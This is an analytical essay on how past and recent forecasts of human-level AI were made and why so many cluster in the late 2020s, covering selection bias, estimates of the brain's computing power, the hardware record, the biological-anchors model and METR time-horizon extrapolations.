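The twenty years in Waltz's essay are the time a machine might need to grow up, as a person does, after being built with the right structure. He expected it to take more than one such attempt. He also thought software and the science of the mind would delay such a machine until well after 2017, so 2037 is closer to an early date for him than to a best guess.

Bostrom's paper shows how much the predicted date depends on which computer the forecaster has in mind. For his lower figure, he used Moravec's brain estimate of 10^14 operations per second. The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 ran at 1.5 × 10^12, which left a 67-fold gap, or six doublings, so he expected hardware parity between 2004 and 2008. Moravec, writing at almost the same time with the same brain estimate, said the 2020s because he was predicting when a $1,000 machine would reach parity.

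Bostrom's upper figure was 10^17, on the assumption that a program would have to imitate every neuron separately, and it gave dates of 2015 to 2024. IBM's Blue Gene/L passed the lower figure by 2005, on schedule. In a postscript that year, Bostrom wrote that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred. In another, in 2008, he said that he had only outlined a case for superintelligence in the first third of the century, and that he put the chance of it by 2033 at less than 50%. He had also written in 1997 that Moore's law probably had little predictive power beyond the next fifteen years, and anyone who agreed could not have used it in 1999 to arrive at a date of 2029.

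Yudkowsky's 2021 is a date for a singularity. His model supposed that computers double in speed every two years of work, and that at some point the computers start doing the work themselves. The next doubling then takes two years, the one after that takes one, the next takes six months, and so on:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

So machines would have reached the human level in 2017, which is the year to compare with the others.

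Sutton thought software had an even chance of arriving within a decade of sufficient hardware. His 50% date was 2040, so he seems to have expected the hardware in about 2030, which is when Moravec expected a $1,000 computer to match the brain. If so, Sutton's date is later than 2030 only because he allowed ten years for software.

Brain estimates varied even more. In his 1978 essay, Moravec rated the brain at 4 × 10^13 bits per second. Waltz's figures imply about 7 × 10^19, nearly two million times as much, though the two men counted bits differently.

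Sensible people using hardware extrapolation have therefore arrived at dates decades apart, so a shared method alone can't explain why four people would name the same year. The four might have made similar assumptions because they read one another. But their central dates for a mind at or above the human level span more than twenty years, about as much as the table's forecasts from 1988 onwards.

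The spread also gives a rough check on the error correlation, ρ. An error that two forecasters share cancels out of the difference between their dates, so that difference reflects only their individual errors. Together, the central dates of the famous four and the table's six forecasts from 1988 onwards (using 2037 for Waltz, 2033 for Bostrom and 2035 for Hutter) have a standard deviation of about 7.6 years, or a variance of 57. If the shared error is typically ten years, a variance of 100, then ρ is 100 ÷ 157, or 0.64. The ten years is a guess and the dates refer to somewhat different events, but the result is within the range of 0.5 to 0.8 that seemed reasonable on other grounds.

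### The forecasts people stopped quoting

By 1980, Good had forecast AGI for 1993 and Moravec for 1988, both by comparing the brain with the falling price of electronics. A reader at the time could have concluded that two experts agreed on roughly 1990. Those dates passed without AGI, and people don't now cite them as evidence for AGI in the late 2020s.

This is a selection effect. When a date passes without AGI, people stop citing the forecast. Forecasts for the distant future also get less attention when AI is improving quickly. The forecasts still cited therefore tend to be for the near future, regardless of who made them or how good the reasoning was. People can also choose among one person's dates. They quote Kurzweil's 2029 but not his 1992 estimate that hardware would match the brain in 2012, and Moravec revised his dates so often that people have many to choose from.

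The same list would also support a consensus on 2035 to 2040. Eder said 2035, and Sutton gave 2040 as his 50% date. According to AI Impacts, the journalist Kevin Drum used hardware trends in 2013 to argue for about 2040. In 1999, Moravec also gave 2040 as his date for human-level machines. If AI had stalled in 2020, people might now be impressed by how closely these four agreed.

Dates with no connection to AI can also fall close to these forecasts. Eder's other argument for 2035 was that world population had long followed a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity on a definite date. Principia Cybernetica Web, a site about systems and evolution, puts that date at around 2035 and points out that population growth is slowing down. *Re: What is the singularity?*, a mailing-list post, puts it at 2029, the same year as Kurzweil's date, but says that it has nothing to do with enhancing intelligence.

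Agreement is easy to find when people look for it afterwards. Suppose twelve people each pick a year at random from the thirty between 2016 and 2045. There are 495 ways to choose four of the twelve, and any given four have about a 1 in 440 chance of picking years within the same three-year span. On average, the twelve picks will include about one group of four that agrees as closely as "2028 to 2030" by chance alone, though some sets of picks will have none and others several.

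Nobody chose Moravec, Vinge, Kurzweil and Legg by searching a list for the four closest dates; they are well known for other reasons. But if people would find a few forecasts that agreed on whichever decade they had come to expect AGI in, then finding them is about as probable when the expectation is wrong as when it is right, which means the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

The remedy is to count all the forecasts, including the failures. The median date of the eight in the table and the famous four is in the early 2030s, so picking out the four barely changes the median. Picking them out mostly hides how widely the forecasts vary, and that three of them (Good's, Moravec's of 1978 and Yudkowsky's) gave dates that have already passed.

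### Who makes a forecast in the first place?

Some selection happens at publication, before anyone compares dates. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* describes several reasons early dates are more likely to be published. One is that people tend to publish opinions they think others don't hold. Another is that someone who expects AI in ten years has more reason to write about it than someone who expects it in a hundred.

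If ten people each wrote a book about the year 2050, and each expected human-level AI in a different decade of the century, those who expected it before 2050 would mention it. The others would describe a 2050 without it and might never give a date, so a collector of predictions might find only the early ones.

Similarly, a database of AI predictions listed Kurzweil's bet with Kapor as a prediction by Kurzweil that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. It did not list Kapor's opposing prediction, although both men had put up money.

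Optimists may also be more likely to enter the field. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that people join AI research partly because they expect progress, and join the smaller field of AGI research because they expect a lot of it. Public predictions made since 2000 fit this argument. The median date was 2033 for AGI researchers, 2051 for other AI researchers, 2030 for futurists and 2101 for everyone else, though there were only six predictions each from futurists and from everyone else. Part of the gap might reflect AGI researchers' greater knowledge rather than bias.

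The four famous forecasters (a futurist, an AGI researcher, a science fiction writer and a roboticist) all belonged to groups likely to predict early dates. No one knows how many years earlier this made their forecasts.

### The exchange under Legg's post

Carl Shulman, a researcher interested in the long-term effects of AI, raised this problem in the comments on Legg's 2009 forecast, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*. He asked whether most people who were as clever as Legg and knew as much about AI and neuroscience would make similarly clustered predictions. He thought not, and wrote that Legg therefore needed a good explanation of why the others disagreed before he could be 90% confident that AGI would arrive between 2018 and 2036.

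Legg replied that he knew few people who followed theoretical neuroscience, cared about using it to design an AGI, and thought about things like the exponential growth of computing. The very few he had asked gave "roughly similar estimates". He added that selection bias was quite likely, both in whom he asked and in who bothers to study all these subjects.

That concession matters more than the agreement Legg reported, because his conditions for being well informed partly select for people who expect AGI soon. Someone who thought it was a century away would have little reason to study all three subjects.

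Shulman then named an exception, Josh Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT with strong expertise in both AI and neuroscience. Tenenbaum disagreed "very strongly" with Legg's estimates, especially the 90%. "Let's hope that he's right," Legg answered. But Legg doubted that cognitive science would help much with AGI, and when Shulman asked how much of it he had read, he said not a lot. He found the papers he had seen shaky and speculative. Legg may have been right about the field, but he set aside the view of the only dissenter named after reading just a few papers.

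Another commenter, Tim Tyler, wrote that his own estimate from October 2008 appeared to agree with Legg's "to the year", but he didn't say whether he meant the mode of 2025 or the mean of 2028. His essay has the same title as Bostrom's paper, so he had probably read some of the same literature. Readers are also probably more likely to comment if their date matches Legg's than if they expect AGI in 2070.

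Legg also said that most of the AGI researchers he knew had almost no internet presence and kept the term out of their papers for fear of looking like cranks. If so, the people who published dates were unrepresentative even of AGI researchers, though it is hard to know whether this made the published dates earlier or later.

### A database of predictions

A larger collection of predictions lets us test some of these suspicions. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used 257 predictions about AI, going back to 1950, that two researchers had gathered for the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Of these, 95 gave a timeline for human-level AI. Stuart Armstrong reduced each timeline to a single year, using the midpoint of any range, so Vinge's window became 2017. Gaps of fifty years between predictions were common, and seven dates fell after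 2100.

Armstrong and Sotala tested two popular theories about how people choose their dates. One is the Maes-Garreau law, according to which predictors expect AI towards the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. They could estimate the predictor's lifespan for 55 predictions, and only 12 of those dates (22%) fell within five years of the expected death. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a cleaned-up version of the database, likewise shows almost no correlation between a predictor's age and the predicted wait (−0.017).

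The other theory is that predictors always say AI is 15 to 25 years away, which is close enough to make their work sound important and far enough off that nobody can prove them wrong during their careers. Armstrong and Sotala did find some evidence for this one. Of the 95 predictions, 34 (36%) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, and 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Three of the eight forecasts in the table above (Good, Yudkowsky and Sutton) also fall in this range.

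Armstrong and Sotala's best-known result, that experts' predictions look just like those of non-experts, was a mistake. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) explains that their spreadsheet had no column for expertise. They had apparently misread a column recording whether a prediction rested on expert authority or on something else, such as a model. Moravec, Kurzweil and Good each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

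The mistake does not affect the overall tendency to predict dates about twenty years ahead, because that count does not separate the two groups. When Armstrong sorted the predictors again, 54% of predictions by AGI researchers and 47% of those by futurists fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for everyone else. He warned that the data were very sparse.

If the four men had followed this habit and said "twenty years from now", their dates would have been 2008, 2013, 2019 and 2029. Instead the wait shrank from forty years for Moravec's hardware to thirty for Kurzweil's Turing test and nineteen for Legg's mean. This proves little, because anyone who picks old forecasts that name the same year will find shorter waits in the later ones. Better evidence is that Kurzweil and Legg did not push their dates back as time passed. Kurzweil kept to 2029 from 1999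 onwards, and Legg predicted 2025 for ten years running.

In their favour, the four famous forecasts were not outliers in the database. By Armstrong's reading, the median predicted date was 2030, and it stayed there after AI Impacts removed duplicates and other doubtful entries and added some missing predictions, leaving 65. AI Impacts' own reading of the same statements gives a median of 2033 to 2037. The four forecasts are therefore near the middle of the public predictions or slightly early, but they don't show how widely the others varied.

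### Asking people before knowing their answers

Surveys avoid part of this problem, because the organisers choose whom to ask before they know what anyone will say. Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011), in *How long until human-level AI?*, questioned 21 people who attended AGI-09, a conference on artificial general intelligence held in the same year as Legg's post. All but four were doing AI research. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* gives the respondents' median dates for a machine that passes the Turing test as 2020 for a 10% chance, 2040 for 50% and 2075 for 90%.

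The respondents' 50% date is eleven years later than Kurzweil's for the same kind of event, and about thirteen years later than the median of Legg's curve. The comparison with Kurzweil is loose because the organisers left the test undefined and suggested a one-hour version only to those who asked. The respondents disagreed strongly about timing. They moved their dates by only a few years when asked to imagine $100 billion in extra funding.

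Nobody picked these 21 people because they agreed, but they were hardly a neutral sample. People who go to a conference on AGI probably expect it sooner than most AI researchers do, yet even they said 2040. In *Machine Intelligence Survey*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2011) polled another self-selected conference audience and got medians of 2028, 2050 and 2150, where 2028 was the date for a 10% chance.

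AI Impacts compared seven surveys with public statements by similar kinds of people. In about half the surveys, the dates were 7 to 23 years later than in the statements, and in the rest they were roughly the same. One would expect this if people with early dates are more eager to announce them, though the groups were only roughly matched.

An older poll included people with less of a stake in AGI. *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions*, a short post written on Sotala's behalf, reports a 1973 survey by the AI researcher Donald Michie. Of 63 people working in or around AI, one expected adult human-level AI in ten years, 16 in twenty, 20 in fifty, and 26 in more than fifty. Moravec was proposing ten years only a few years later, so almost nobody in Michie's sample would have agreed with him. The median answer was fifty years, a round-number option that points to 2023, within a few years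 of the late-2020s dates.

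## If it is one forecast, was its reasoning sound?

Forecasts that share their errors are little better as evidence than a single forecast, but a single forecast would still be useful if it were well founded. The reasoning behind the late-2020s dates rests on three premises: that people can estimate roughly how much computing a brain does, that computing power will keep growing at a predictable rate, and that human-level AI will arrive soon after computers are powerful enough. Moravec and Kurzweil needed all three. Vinge and Legg relied less on an estimate of the brain's computing, but they also expected faster computers to bring AI closer.

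### How much computing does a brain do?

The most thorough study of this question is by Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, who consulted more than 30 experts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. In its *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), he concluded that 10^15 FLOPS is more likely than not to be enough to do anything a brain can do, given the right software. He put the probability that more than 10^21 is needed below 10%. Moravec's 10^14 and Kurzweil's 2 × 10^16 both fall within his central range of 10^13 to 10^17, but that range spans a factor of 10,000, so this is only weak support for their estimates.

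The central range comes from counting the signals that neurons send one another:

10^14 to 10^15 synapses × 0.1 to 1 signals a second = 10^13 to 10^15 signals a second

10^13 to 10^15 signals × 1 to 100 operations each = 10^13 to 10^17 FLOPS

Carlsmith thinks this range also covers the computation that determines whether each neuron fires, and probably learning too. He assumes that the brain's other signalling, such as slower chemical signals, adds little to the total.

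None of this depends on the retina. It is closer to Kurzweil's method, which also multiplied the number of connections by a rate. But Kurzweil assumed that every connection works 200 times a second, the maximum possible if a connection takes about five milliseconds to reset. Carlsmith found it more plausible that neurons fire once a second or less on average. At one signal a second, Kurzweil's estimate drops from 2 × 10^16 to 10^14, which is Moravec's figure. The exact match is a coincidence, and allowing 100 operations per signal would undo it. Still, Kurzweil's choice of rate may explain much of the two-hundredfold difference between his estimate and Moravec's.

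Carlsmith also tried Moravec's approach of estimating the computation needed to imitate one part of the brain, then scaling up to the whole. He doubts Moravec's figure for the retina because it assumes that the retina only detects edges and motion. The retina can also anticipate movement, signal that something expected is missing, and adapt to changes in light. Neural networks that predict the retina's output suggest 10^13 to 10^14 FLOPS for the retina alone, at least ten thousand times Moravec's figure. Those networks may use more computation than necessary, though, and Carlsmith gives them little weight. Scaling up from the retina to the brain then multiplies the estimate by a thousand to a million, depending on whether one compares neurons, volume, energy use or something else.

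Carlsmith repeated the exercise with the visual cortex, which processes signals from the eyes. A program that recognises objects in pictures needs about 10^10 FLOPS to handle ten images a second, roughly the human rate. He then had to guess how much of the visual cortex does comparable work (his middle guess was 1%) and how far the program falls short of a person (a factor of 100). These guesses imply 10^15 to 10^16 FLOPS for the whole brain, but he calls them "very made-up".

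### Measuring communication instead

AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* avoids the question of how many operations a neuron performs. TEPS, or traversed edges per second, measures how fast a computer moves information around inside itself. In the standard test, the computer searches a huge random network of points and links, and its score is the number of links it follows each second. A brain can't take the test, but it is already a network, so AI Impacts counted each signal crossing a synapse as one link followed:

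1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses × 0.1 to 2 signals a second = 1.8 × 10^13 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS

Sequoia, the best supercomputer on this test in 2014, scored 2.3 × 10^13, just inside the range. The comparison is loose because each point in the test network has about 32 links, while a neuron has thousands. AI Impacts chose to measure communication partly because signals between neurons are easier to count than operations inside them, and partly because large computers often do more work moving data than calculating with it.

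Grace (2015), in *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity*, used the result to estimate when renting as many TEPS (traversed edges per second) as a brain performs would cost $100 an hour. The estimated price at the time was $4,700 to $170,000 an hour. If it fell tenfold every four years, it would reach $100 in seven to fourteen years, between 2022 and 2029.

This new support for the 2020s is weaker than it looks, because Grace called the rate of price decline a "fairly wild guess" and $100 an hour is far above Moravec's price of $1,000 for a computer. Over the three years that AI Impacts uses to spread out a computer's cost, $100 an hour comes to about $2.6 million. At the same rate of decline, reaching $1,000 takes almost another 14 years, which puts hardware parity between about 2036 and 2043.

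| Method | Estimate for the whole brain | Relation to Moravec's retina argument |
|---|---|---|
| Counting signals | 10^13 to 10^17 FLOPS | Separate |
| Moravec's retina figure, scaled several ways | 10^12 to 10^15 calculations a second | Reuses it |
| Neural networks that imitate the retina | 10^16 to 10^20 FLOPS | New figure for the retina, same step from retina to brain |
| Visual cortex, middle guesses | 10^15 to 10^16 FLOPS | Different tissue, same kind of scaling |
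| Energy: the most a 20-watt computer could do | About 7 × 10^21 FLOPS, as a rough ceiling | Separate |
| Communication | 1.8 × 10^13 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS | Separate |

The communication estimate and Carlsmith's count of signals are independent of Moravec's argument but not of each other. Both start by multiplying the number of synapses by how often neurons fire, so an error in the firing rate would put both off by the same factor.

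Some people put the requirement far higher. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, allows 1 million to 10 million operations for each signal at a synapse, according to a commenter there. That is 10,000 to 100,000 times Carlsmith's maximum of 100. Closing that gap would take another 13 to 17 doublings, or 20 to 25 years at 18 months each, so cheap hardware would not be powerful enough by the late 2020s.

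Carlsmith thinks the truth is more likely to lie below his range than above it. He compares the problem to planning a brick bridge when the only example is a steel one. You might work out that 100,000 bricks would do the same job as the steel, but you still wouldn't know how few bricks a bridge needs. Similarly, the brain is evidence that some amount of computing is enough, but a better design might need much less. Moravec's figure has held up as a reasonable guess at a sufficient amount, but nobody has shown that AI will need that much.

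### The hardware record

Predictions about hardware are easier to check, as long as the measure stays the same. A supercomputer's score on LINPACK, which uses very precise arithmetic, is a poor guide to how fast a graphics card runs a neural network on less precise 16-bit numbers.

| Prediction | Measure | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988: 10^13 in a $10 million supercomputer before 2010 | Operations per second | Reached in 2008, by Yudkowsky's reckoning |
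| Moravec, 1998: 10^14 in a $1,000 computer in the 2020s | Instructions per second on a general-purpose machine | Roughly reached in 2025, if a graphics card counts |
| Kurzweil, 1999: 2 × 10^16 for $1,000 by about 2019 | Calculations per second, precision not stated | About 2,000 times too high for 2020 |
| Legg, 2009: about 10^18 by 2020 | FLOPS on LINPACK, fastest supercomputer | About 4 × 10^17 in 2020; 10^18 passed in 2022 |
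| Legg, 2009 talk: 10^15 on a desktop by the early 2020s | FLOPS, precision not stated | About ten times too high at 32-bit precision |

Legg's supercomputer prediction was the most precise, and it was nearly right. Fugaku, a Japanese machine that cost about $1 billion, reached 40% of his figure in 2020. Two years later, the American machine Frontier became the first to pass 10^18 operations per second on LINPACK.

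Moravec's 1998 prediction also did well, although how well depends on what counts as a computer. When Grace checked his price curve in 2015, a billion FLOPS cost about $3, while the curve implied $1. By 2020, according to Carlsmith, a $10,000 chip could do up to 10^14 FLOPS. Nvidia's RTX 5080 graphics card, released in January 2025 for $999, does about 5.6 × 10^13 FLOPS at 32-bit precision and about twice that at 16-bit. By the conversion Grace used, Moravec's 10^14 instructions per second come to about 4.3 × 10^13 FLOPS, which the card exceeds. But its price doesn't include the computer it needs, and a graphics card is fast only when it can do the same thing to many numbers at once. Moravec was rating general-purpose machines, and a computer's ordinary processor is much slower than the card.

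Kurzweil's prediction failed by any of these measures. At the 2020 price, $1,000 bought about 10^13 FLOPS. His figure is still nearly 200 times what the 2025 card delivers at 16-bit precision, and about 20 times what it delivers at 4-bit, the lowest precision. He had assumed both a high computing requirement and a yearly doubling of computing power per dollar, but that growth slowed.

Legg's example shows how much growth in computing power slowed on desktops. The two graphics cards in his 2009 post, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, did about 10^13 FLOPS at 32-bit precision. Two of the 2025 cards do about eleven times as much, a doubling every four years or so. The cards may not have cost the same, and counting lower-precision arithmetic makes the growth look faster. Even so, this is much slower than the yearly doubling that Moravec and Kurzweil saw in the late 1990s.

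The trend did continue, but nobody could have predicted its speed from the old charts. The supercomputer record also held up better than the desktop one, partly because governments and companies were willing to buy bigger machines, so it reflects spending as well as progress in chips.

### The case against the whole method

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky used an imaginary debate among himself, Moravec, Open Philanthropy and others to attack the premise that connects computing power to AI. He accepted that AGI would come eventually, but objected to using the brain to predict when.

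He argues that the date depends on three things: the computing power available, people's knowledge of how to build minds, and the computing power AGI requires at each level of knowledge. That requirement falls as knowledge grows, and AGI arrives when the rising supply of computing power meets it. Forecasters have a good graph of the supply, but no graph of knowledge and almost no idea how knowledge translates into a requirement. The brain gives them one data point, the amount of computing that evolution ended up using, but evolution worked by very different methods from engineers.

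Yudkowsky illustrates this with energy. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict AGI for the year engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. We can see the comparison is silly because we know how differently brains and chips use energy. He thinks they use computation just as differently, and that comparing operations per second seems reasonable only because we know less about how they use computation.

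Yudkowsky imagines Moravec replying that evolution is blind, so engineers with as much computing power as evolution used should be able to find a design that works. Yudkowsky answers that, by the same reasoning, the supercomputers of the time should already have matched the vision and agility of spiders.

The energy analogy goes a little too far, since more computing power has often made AI programs better, while more electricity alone has not. But the main argument doesn't depend on the analogy. If nobody knows how fast the computing requirement is falling, a precise estimate of the brain's computing power and a precise chart of computer prices still don't give a date. McCarthy told Moravec much the same thing in 1976.

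### Was Moravec misread?

The imaginary debate opens with Moravec predicting strong AI for about 2010, but several readers objected in the comments that he had not predicted this. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, quoted the passage from Moravec's 1988 book that Yudkowsky seemed to have in mind. In that passage, 2010 is only the date for a powerful enough supercomputer. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster, went through the book and found predictions of human-equivalent power on a personal computer in 40 years and machines that surpass people within 50.

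Yudkowsky replied that Moravec might have revised his argument by 1998, after ten years had made the earlier date look less likely. That doesn't answer the objection, because the later dates are already in the 1988 book. Moravec explained his reasons more fully in 1998. He thought nobody would use a $20 million machine to produce one artificial human when millions of real ones were available, so AI would have to wait until the hardware was cheap. Yudkowsky's charge fits Moravec's essays of the 1970s much better, because in those he expected human-level machines in about ten years.

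Christiano also complained that Yudkowsky had not compared the method with any alternative. Saying that a forecasting method never works means little unless another worked better over the same period. Christiano thought forecasts based on the brain had "fared relatively well" against the alternatives. His demand for a comparison was fair, but it was hard to meet in 2021, when none of the late-2020s dates had arrived.

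Carl Shulman, who had challenged Legg's confidence in 2009, defended the emphasis on hardware. He argued that forecasters should pay most attention to computing power, though it isn't the only input, because it had grown by many orders of magnitude while the number of people working on AI had grown by only a few. He granted that growth in computing per dollar had slowed, to Moravec's and Kurzweil's surprise, and that AI was years behind Moravec's forecasts. But the AI boom was happening at about the scale of computing Moravec had pointed to, and Shulman thought Moravec's methods were "looking pretty good, given the difficulty of the problem".

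Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, asked how this could be right when old algorithms are hopeless at any scale. No amount of computing power would make ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that matched patterns in sentences, compete with OpenAI's language model GPT-3. Mark Xu suggested that each algorithm improves with more computing power only up to a point, and that new algorithms matter largely because they let researchers use the next increase. On this view, hardware determines the pace of progress, provided somebody finds the next algorithm in time.

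Christiano described chess experiments in which the relative importance of hardware and software depended on which year's standard of play was used. They compared Fritz, which won the world computer chess championship in 1995, with Stockfish 8, a modern program. A team with Stockfish could have won in 1995 while spending about a fiftieth as much on computing as the winner did. A team with Fritz and modern hardware could have won while spending much less than a thousandth as much, so hardware contributed more to reaching the 1995 standard. But no realistic amount of hardware could bring Fritz up to the 2015 standard, so software was far more important for reaching that level.

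### Running a mind and training one

Moravec's and Kurzweil's brain estimates are for the computing power needed to *run* a mind. Modern AI systems also have to be *trained*, which means running them over a huge number of examples and adjusting them each time. Training can take vastly more computation than running the trained system. Carlsmith gives the example of an image-recognition network that needs about 10^10 operations to classify one picture but took about 10^19 to train, a billion times more.

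In Yudkowsky's debate, the Open Philanthropy character blames Moravec for missing something obvious. Yudkowsky answers that it wasn't obvious in 1988, when programmers wrote a chess program and ran it, and neural networks with more than a few layers could not learn properly.

Moravec had partly seen the difference by 1998. In his paper on computer hardware and the brain, he predicted that big computers "at the factory", perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the one inside a robot, would process large training sets, and that manufacturers would copy the results into every robot. This describes fairly well how companies now train a model once and run many copies. But he did not adjust his date for it, and a factor of a thousand may be far too small.

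In a 2020 draft report known as "biological anchors", Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy based her forecast on when someone would be able to afford the computing to *train* a system that could transform the world as much as AGI would. She drew on Carlsmith's work for the brain, so her figure for running a mind is not a separate estimate. Her anchors are different guesses at how much computing training would require. The smallest is roughly the computing a brain does while a person grows up, and the largest is all the computing that animals' nervous systems did during evolution. Those in between are estimates for training a brain-sized neural network. Cotra then took a weighted average of the anchors.

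Alexander (2022), in *Biological Anchors*, puts the requirement at about 10^16 FLOPS for running such a system and about 10^33 total operations for training it. A computer running at 10^16 FLOPS would take 10^17 seconds, or about three billion years, to complete that training. So hardware parity in Moravec's sense could arrive decades before anyone could afford the training.

AI training had already reached the smallest anchor, one lifetime of a brain's computing, by 2020 if Moravec was right that a brain does 10^14 operations a second. At that rate, a brain does about 10^23 operations in its first thirty years, and training GPT-3 took about as many. GPT-3 was not a human-level mind, so either one lifetime's computing is not enough or the methods of 2020 used it much less efficiently than a child does.

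### What became of Cotra's forecast

Cotra's report gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. By 2022 she had moved her own median to about 2040. Alexander (2026) judges in *What Happened With Bio Anchors* that the report got most of the hard parts right, including the giant data centres, but that a date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible.

He traces the error mainly to one number, the rate at which algorithms improve. In 2025 John Crox compared the assumptions in Tom Davidson's 2023 update of the model with data from the research group Epoch. Cotra and Davidson had expected *effective compute*, the amount of computing adjusted for better algorithms, to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. They were fairly close on spending and on the price of computing. But they expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, and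 the real figure was about 200%.

By a rough calculation, the choice of growth rate moves the date by about eight years. Getting from GPT-3's 10^23 operations to 10^33 requires a ten-billion-fold increase. That takes 18 years at 3.6-fold growth a year, which gives 2038, and just under ten years at 10.7-fold, which gives about 2030. Cotra's median was later than either date, partly because she also gave weight to much larger requirements. Davidson's model gave 2030 when Crox put Epoch's numbers into it.

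Cotra warned that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model. Her main source was a study of image recognition, which found that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for general intelligence because she expected it to be a harder target than a single benchmark. Later research found that algorithms improve fastest on hard problems with plenty of room left for improvement, so her adjustment went in the wrong direction.

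Both sides of the 2021 argument can find support here. The growth of knowledge, which Yudkowsky said nobody could graph, made Cotra's date wrong. But he also expected researchers to need a new approach that would make her calculations irrelevant, and he suspected that GPT-style models would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. Alexander sees no such break as of 2026. Progress has mostly followed the scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the computing and data used to train it, and researchers could measure algorithmic progress after all.

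However, Crox calculated his 2030 date in 2025 with data that Cotra didn't have, and Alexander finds it persuasive because it matches what other people now expect. Until AGI arrives, this only shows that the model's output can match current opinion once someone corrects its inputs, which doesn't make the date a successful prediction. The requirement, whether 10^33 or any other number, is still a guess.

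### A right date from wrong steps

The evidence since 2020 supports the idea that computing power drives AI, but not that it does so alone. In the 10.7-fold yearly growth that Epoch measured, computing contributed a factor of about 3.6 and algorithms a factor of about 3. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms supplied nearly half the growth. Some of their contribution may also depend on hardware, since researchers with more computing power can run more experiments. The computing factor also includes bigger budgets and longer training runs, whereas Moravec and Kurzweil based their dates on falling prices.

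This means that AGI could arrive in the late 2020s even though several steps in the forecasters' reasoning were wrong. Moravec based his date on when a $1,000 computer would be powerful enough, because he thought nobody would spend tens of millions of dollars to build one artificial mind. Companies have since spent far more than that on AI. If he had foreseen this, his method would have given a date of about 2010, when a $10 million supercomputer was powerful enough to run a mind by his estimate. That would have been much too early, because he left out most of the computation needed for training. His errors about budgets and training therefore moved his date in opposite directions.

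Moravec may deserve more credit than this suggests. When $1,000 buys one brain's worth of computing, $10 million buys ten thousand times as much. In a year, that hardware could do about 3 × 10^25 operations, 300 times what GPT-3's training took. Waiting for cheap hardware therefore left some computing power for training and failed attempts, although he chose the $1,000 price for a different reason. Shulman reads him roughly this way, as predicting AGI once brain-scale computing became cheap enough for ordinary research.

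Kurzweil's reasoning looks worse. If a machine passes his Turing test in 2029, he will have named the right year, but his hardware forecast was off by a factor of about 2,000, and the software will have come from training neural networks on data, not from scanning brains as he expected. Legg's case for the 2020s would hold up better. His supercomputer forecast was only two years early, and he had said that algorithms were the main question and that deep networks might provide them. But he chose 2025 before he worked out most of that argument.

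The method could not have singled out the late 2020s even if the forecasters had done everything correctly. Someone in 1998 who knew Carlsmith's range for the computing power needed to match the brain, and knew that computing per dollar would double exactly every 18 months, would still have had a 20-year window. Starting from a personal computer that ran 10^8 instructions per second, and treating instructions per second and FLOPS as equal, they would have put hardware parity between 2023 and 2043, before adding any time for software or training.

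## Do the forecasts of 2025 and 2026 give the old dates separate support?

By late 2026 several well-known forecasters expected AI to overtake human experts in 2027 or 2028, slightly ahead of Kurzweil's 2029. They measured what existing AI systems could do and extended the trend, instead of starting from the brain. Moravec and Kurzweil could not do this in the 1990s because no AI system was general enough. If the new dates rest on new evidence, preferably more than one piece, they could therefore support the old dates in a way the old dates can't support each other.

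### Task length instead of brain size

The best-known measurements come from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do. Its researchers time human experts on a set of software tasks and give the same tasks to AI models. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that the model completes at a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%. A model with an 80% horizon of three hours completes 80% of tasks that take an expert three hours, though it may finish them in minutes.

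METR first found that time horizons were doubling every seven months, a result that Astral Codex Ten's *AI Futures Blogging and AMA* mentions while asking whether the true rate might be faster. To get a date from this, a forecaster picks the horizon that AGI would need and counts doublings:

date = starting date + doubling time × log₂(required horizon ÷ present horizon)

This is Moravec's formula with hours of work in place of operations per second. We can start from May 2026, when METR measured an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's model Mythos. That figure appears in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). For a faster doubling time, we can use 4.25 months, the middle of the range in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

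| Required horizon at 80% success | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4.25 months |
|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | February 2027 | November 2026 |
| A working month (167 hours) | September 2029 | May 2028 |
| A working year (2,000 hours) | October 2031 | August 2029 |

The required horizon is as much a guess as the brain-compute estimate was. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, used horizons to predict when an "automated coder" would arrive, meaning an AI so good that a leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit that nobody knows what horizon an AI would need to reach this level, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

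They also point out that people disagree strongly about whether doubling times will keep getting shorter. If the first doubling takes 4.25 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 42.5 months, so the horizon would pass every finite length by late 2029. The choice of target would then hardly matter, though it matters a great deal if the doubling time is constant.

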